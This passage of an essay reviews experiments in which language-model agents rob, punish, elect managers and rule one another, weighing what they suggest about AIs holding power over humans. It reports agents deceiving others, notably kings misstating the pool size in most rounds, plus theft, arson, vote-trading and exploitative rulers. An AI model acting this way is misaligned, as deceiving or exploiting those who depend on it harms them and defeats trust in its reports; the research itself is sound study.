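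Moral concern is the only one of these reasons that does not depend on what humans could do for AIs or to them. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute British women's right to vote mostly to changed values, partly because it did not threaten to redistribute much wealth from rich to poor. *Conquered or Granted?* finds that politicians who extended the vote to women were more often seeking votes, so even this example is uncertain. In 1830, the British minister responsible for the colonies warned that the extinction of Tasmania's Aboriginal people would leave a permanent stain on the British government, but his concern did not persuade the settlers to give up any land.

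In a very rich AI economy, keeping humans comfortable might take such a small share of resources that AIs would do it even if they cared only a little about humans. That would help only if the AIs who cared could restrain the ones who wanted human land. The British and US governments often failed to restrain their own settlers who wanted Indigenous land.

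## What AI agents have done in experiments with punishment and rule

Since 2024, researchers have let language models rob, punish, govern and vote against one another in simple games. Nobody has seen AI agents with land or weapons of their own decide how to treat a weaker party. The games are weak evidence for three reasons. The agents play for tokens or imaginary food, so they risk nothing outside the game. They learned from human writing, including Hobbes and reports of similar experiments with people, so they may be repeating what they have read. The models tested are also older and less capable than the best models of late 2026.

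### Nine agents and one ruler

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to run nine agents in a test of Hobbes's argument. (The first author is Gordon Dai, not the Wei Dai who wrote about merging.) Each agent started with 10 units of land and 2 of food. Every day it ate 1 unit of food and either farmed, traded, robbed or gave something away. A robbery victim could resist, in which case strength and luck decided the fight, or concede and become the robber's subordinate in return for protection from other robbers.

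In all four main runs, every agent ended up under one ruler. Across 85 runs, including many with altered settings, robbery fell from 39 to 4 per cent of actions after a single ruler emerged. Farming rose from 48 to 74 per cent, and trade from 13 to 23 per cent.

The rules made this outcome likely. Conceding was permanent, and an agent that conceded brought all its subordinates with it. The number of independent agents could only fall, and eight concessions were enough to put all nine under one ruler. The ruler didn't have to be much stronger than the rest. Under the game's formula, an agent stronger than about 98 per cent of its rivals would beat an average one only 60 per cent of the time.

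The agents had no way to set up a court or share power, the main alternatives to a single ruler. Dai and colleagues also told them to be self-centred and explained that conceding made sense after many defeats by the same robber. Some of the fall in violence was automatic, because subordinates could not resist their superiors.

Even with these rules, a single ruler did not always emerge quickly. Agents that remembered only the previous day took more than 90 days on average to produce one, and sometimes never did. When the researchers restricted the model to its most likely answers, the agents only robbed and fought back, which delayed or prevented the emergence of a ruler. A fairer test would let agents leave their ruler, as people could in Gross and colleagues' experiment.

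### Joining a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents running the same model played a game of fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent chose to join either a group whose members could punish and reward one another or a group whose members could not. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and shared out equally. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target one.

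If everyone helped punish, each agent needed to spend little. When all seven agents were in the punishing group, one that kept its 20 tokens gained about 15 by doing so, but lost 18 if each of the other six spent one token punishing it. However, each of the six could save its token by leaving the punishing to others, which is called second-order free riding.

The researchers compared the models with people in a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues:

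| Players | Joined the punishing group | Average contribution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93%, by the end | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

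Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-4o agents nearly always joined the group that allowed punishment, but they hardly ever punished anyone. People joined it too, but they punished more often than they rewarded. The three models had few obvious cheats to punish, since none of their agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer. GPT-4o agents did keep almost a third of their tokens, and the other agents rarely punished them for it. These models were willing to join a group where they could be punished, but the experiment doesn't show that they would pay to punish an agent that persistently contributed little.

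The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One o1-mini agent wrote that it would contribute nothing because this maximised its own payoff. If more capable agents generally reason this way, fewer of them might choose to live under an enforcer. However, o3-mini at medium effort joined the punishing group every time, and the researchers ran o1-preview only once. *PAVE* (2026), a later paper on rule-breaking among AI agents, therefore goes too far in describing reasoning models as systematically choosing the group without enforcement.

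In Teo's (2026) *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the chance to punish didn't raise contributions. Groups of four agents played ten rounds of a similar game using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. The models came in six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. In the human studies Teo used for comparison, people contributed about 3 of their 20 tokens in the last round when they could not punish one another, and about 15 when they could. All six sizes of Qwen contributed slightly less when punishment was possible. The 7-billion-parameter model's contribution fell from 15.6 to 13.6 tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model's fell from 8.0 to 7.5.

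The 7-billion-parameter model gave generously without any threat, so punishment could not have improved its behaviour much. The largest model could have contributed much more but didn't. Three of the smaller models tended to punish the members who gave the most, which would discourage generosity in anyone who learned from it. But the agents seem to have learned little, since they did not retaliate when punished and their contributions did not decline over the rounds as people's do.

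An enforcer can deter only agents that change their behaviour when they expect punishment. Agents that could run factories would surely do this better than a small Qwen model, so Teo's result is weak evidence about them. Teo's software also sometimes failed to read an agent's answer and counted it as no punishment, so the agents may have punished more than Teo recorded.

### Managers, elections and pay

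In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave only one agent, the manager, the power to punish. Groups of five played twenty rounds, again with 20 tokens each and a pot multiplied by 1.6. The manager could see what each worker had contributed, while workers saw only the total. In each round the manager could spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and 10 on rewards, all from its own earnings. Each token spent on punishment took three from a worker, and each token spent on rewards gave a worker three.

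In experiments by Seyedin and colleagues, xAI's Grok 3 cooperated, meaning it contributed any amount at all, 16 per cent of the time without a manager and 100 per cent of the time with one. But only the agents with a manager could talk to one another. With talk but no manager, Grok cooperated 95 per cent of the time, so talk could account for nearly all of the improvement. Alibaba's Qwen Plus went from 0 to 62 per cent with talk alone. With both talk and a manager, it cooperated between 56 and 76 per cent of the time, depending on how the group chose the manager.

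Groups that mixed five different models provide better evidence, because their members could talk whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, every mix cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time. Without one, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the mixes that included Qwen, and only half a point lower in the mix that did not. Even without a manager, four agents running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept one Qwen agent cooperating almost all the time. But when a mixed group without a manager contained both Grok and Qwen, those two were contributing almost nothing by the last round.

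The manager's budget may help explain why Qwen did worse in groups of its own kind. A worker gains 13.6 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20. The manager can take away 30 tokens in all, which is 15 each from two cheats but only 10 each from three. Punishment alone can therefore deter two cheats but not three. Anderlini and colleagues' model has the same weakness, since thieves are safer when there are many of them. An enforcer with limited force may depend on most agents already being willing to obey.

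The groups held elections every five rounds. Groups whose agents all used the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups did so in 4 of 48, and each time the job passed between Grok and Claude. Challengers split the votes against the manager, who could also vote for itself. Most groups were cooperating well under their managers and had little reason to replace them, so these elections don't show whether agents would remove a manager who exploited them.

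Paying the manager extra, which Duffy and Kim did not do in their experiment with people, led to more private bargaining. Seyedin and colleagues compared an unpaid manager with one who earned 5 extra tokens a round, and counted private offers to trade votes for favours:

| Model | Offers per 100 turns, no salary | With a salary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
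| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The two sides kept only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace from start to finish. A private deal is not necessarily corrupt, and groups managed by Claude were among the highest earners. But a prize of five tokens, tiny compared with control of an economy, was enough to get three models to bargain that had not done so before.

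Hiding from agents who had punished them and why had a smaller effect. Broken promises rose from 0 to 2 per cent for Claude, 2.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 4.3 per cent for Grok. These differences could be chance, because Seyedin and colleagues ran each version only five times. With no manager and no talk, Grok cooperated 16 per cent of the time in one batch of games and 4.5 per cent in another, a larger difference than any of these.

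*PAVE* also describes a study in which groups with elected leaders earned more and lasted longer than groups without them. It points out that the earlier studies it reviews did not test whether agents would keep obeying after enforcement stopped. Agents that obeyed only under threat might return to robbery as soon as a shared enforcer failed.

### Towns that could vote to punish

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment, in which five simulated towns of ten agents each ran for fifteen days. Agents had to earn energy to survive. They could talk, trade, steal, threaten one another and set fire to buildings, although each town's rules banned theft, violence and arson. Any agent at the town hall could propose a new rule or a punishment, including the permanent removal of another agent. A proposal passed if at least 70 per cent of those voting supported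 it.

The towns had the same rules and differed only in the models that ran the agents. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own report on the experiment, gives these results:

| Agents' model | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within seven days because they neglected to earn energy |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town collapsed after about four days |
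| A mixture of models | 352 | Seven agents died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime was still rising at the end |

These figures come from one run of each town, though Emergence AI says other runs followed the same broad pattern. Gizmodo noted that the experiment does not seem to define a crime. Even so, the differences are large enough to show that a ban on theft and a procedure for punishing thieves do not by themselves produce order. The 70 per cent rule may have made punishment difficult. If all ten agents voted, including the accused, a gang of four could block the punishment of any of its members.

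Claude's town was peaceful, but its agents rarely disagreed. Of the 332 votes they cast on 58 proposals, 98 per cent were in favour. A group that agrees this often has little need for an enforcer, as Hobbes argued about bees.

Claude agents behaved differently in the mixed town, where some stole and intimidated others. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the population around it. A model that is kind among its own copies might therefore become less kind among rivals, which weakens the hope that kind AIs would protect humans out of affection.

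### Kings and peasants

In most of these experiments, the agents have equal power, or at least an equal chance of gaining it. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested what a model does when it rules over agents that cannot stop it. Humans might be in a position closer to that of the ruled agents.

Four agents running the same model shared a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled before the next round, up to a maximum of $120, so together they could take $60 every round without shrinking it. If they left less than $12, the pool was permanently lost. Each agent earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left.

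In the basic game, all four agents chose at once and could take up to $30 each. In another version, three "workers" chose first, and a "boss" then saw what was left and could also take up to $30. A "king" had no limit and could take everything that three "peasants" had left. Borah ran each version five times per model. These are the results for six of the eleven models:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 rounds, equal agents | With a boss | With a king | Share of the remaining pool the king took each round |
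|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 30% |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 40% |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 96% |

Most kings ruined themselves along with their peasants. Suppose each peasant takes $12, leaving $84. A king who takes it all earns 28 and ends the game. A king who takes $24 earns 8 from that and 15 from the $60 still in the pool. The pool then recovers fully, so he can earn 23 every round, or 276 over the whole game. Olson's stationary bandit would choose the second course. The models seemed to understand this, because they picked the better option at least 92 per cent of the time when Borah asked them to choose between taking everything and a sustainable plan. But most did not act on it when they were king.

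GPT-4o and o3 behaved most like the ruler in Olson's theory. In runs that lasted to the end, their kings took little at first and then a large share in the final round, as the theory predicts for a ruler about to lose power.

The peasants sometimes helped destroy the pool. GPT-5 agents took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 8 per cent of their decisions when there was no king, and in 64 per cent when they were peasants. Some peasants reasoned that restraint was pointless when the king could take whatever they left. People have the same reason to spend their savings if they expect a ruler to seize them.

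More runs survived when the ruler's power was limited. Across all eleven models, adding a boss reduced the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds by 35 per cent, while adding a king reduced it by 73 per cent. GPT-5 survived every run under a boss but none under a king. If humans had any say in the design of an AI enforcer, a fixed limit on what it could take might protect them better than an appeal to its long-term interests.

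In a fourth version, only the king knew the size of the pool, and he told the peasants a figure before they chose. For the six models in the table, the king announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated the pool, which encouraged the peasants to take less and left more for the king. Humans who relied on an enforcer's own accounts of what it collected could be misled in the same way.

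Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with "Agent D" and "Agent A" to check whether the models were acting out stories about kings. The change made no clear difference to the behaviour of GPT-4o, the most restrained model in the table, or GPT-4o-mini, the greediest. The words therefore probably did not cause the behaviour, although a model might still recognise the game from its training.

Borah also reports that GPT-4o kings took about as much in the first round as human kings did in the original experiment. This comparison is unreliable because the human figures show kings taking $18.16 from a pool in which peasants had left only $13.41.

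The kings gave their peasants nothing in return for what they took, whereas Olson's ruler keeps out other thieves. The peasants also could not talk, leave or fight back. The game is therefore a harsh test of a ruler's restraint, and it doesn't show whether an enforcer that protected its subjects would be worth having.

None of these experiments put humans under an AI ruler. In the closest test, by Seyedin and colleagues, five of the six models cooperated at least 96 per cent of the time whether they were told the other players were people, AIs or a mixture. That is mildly encouraging, but the supposed humans could vote, become manager and punish like the other players. Borah's peasants could do none of these things, and most of the games with a king ended early because the pool had collapsed.
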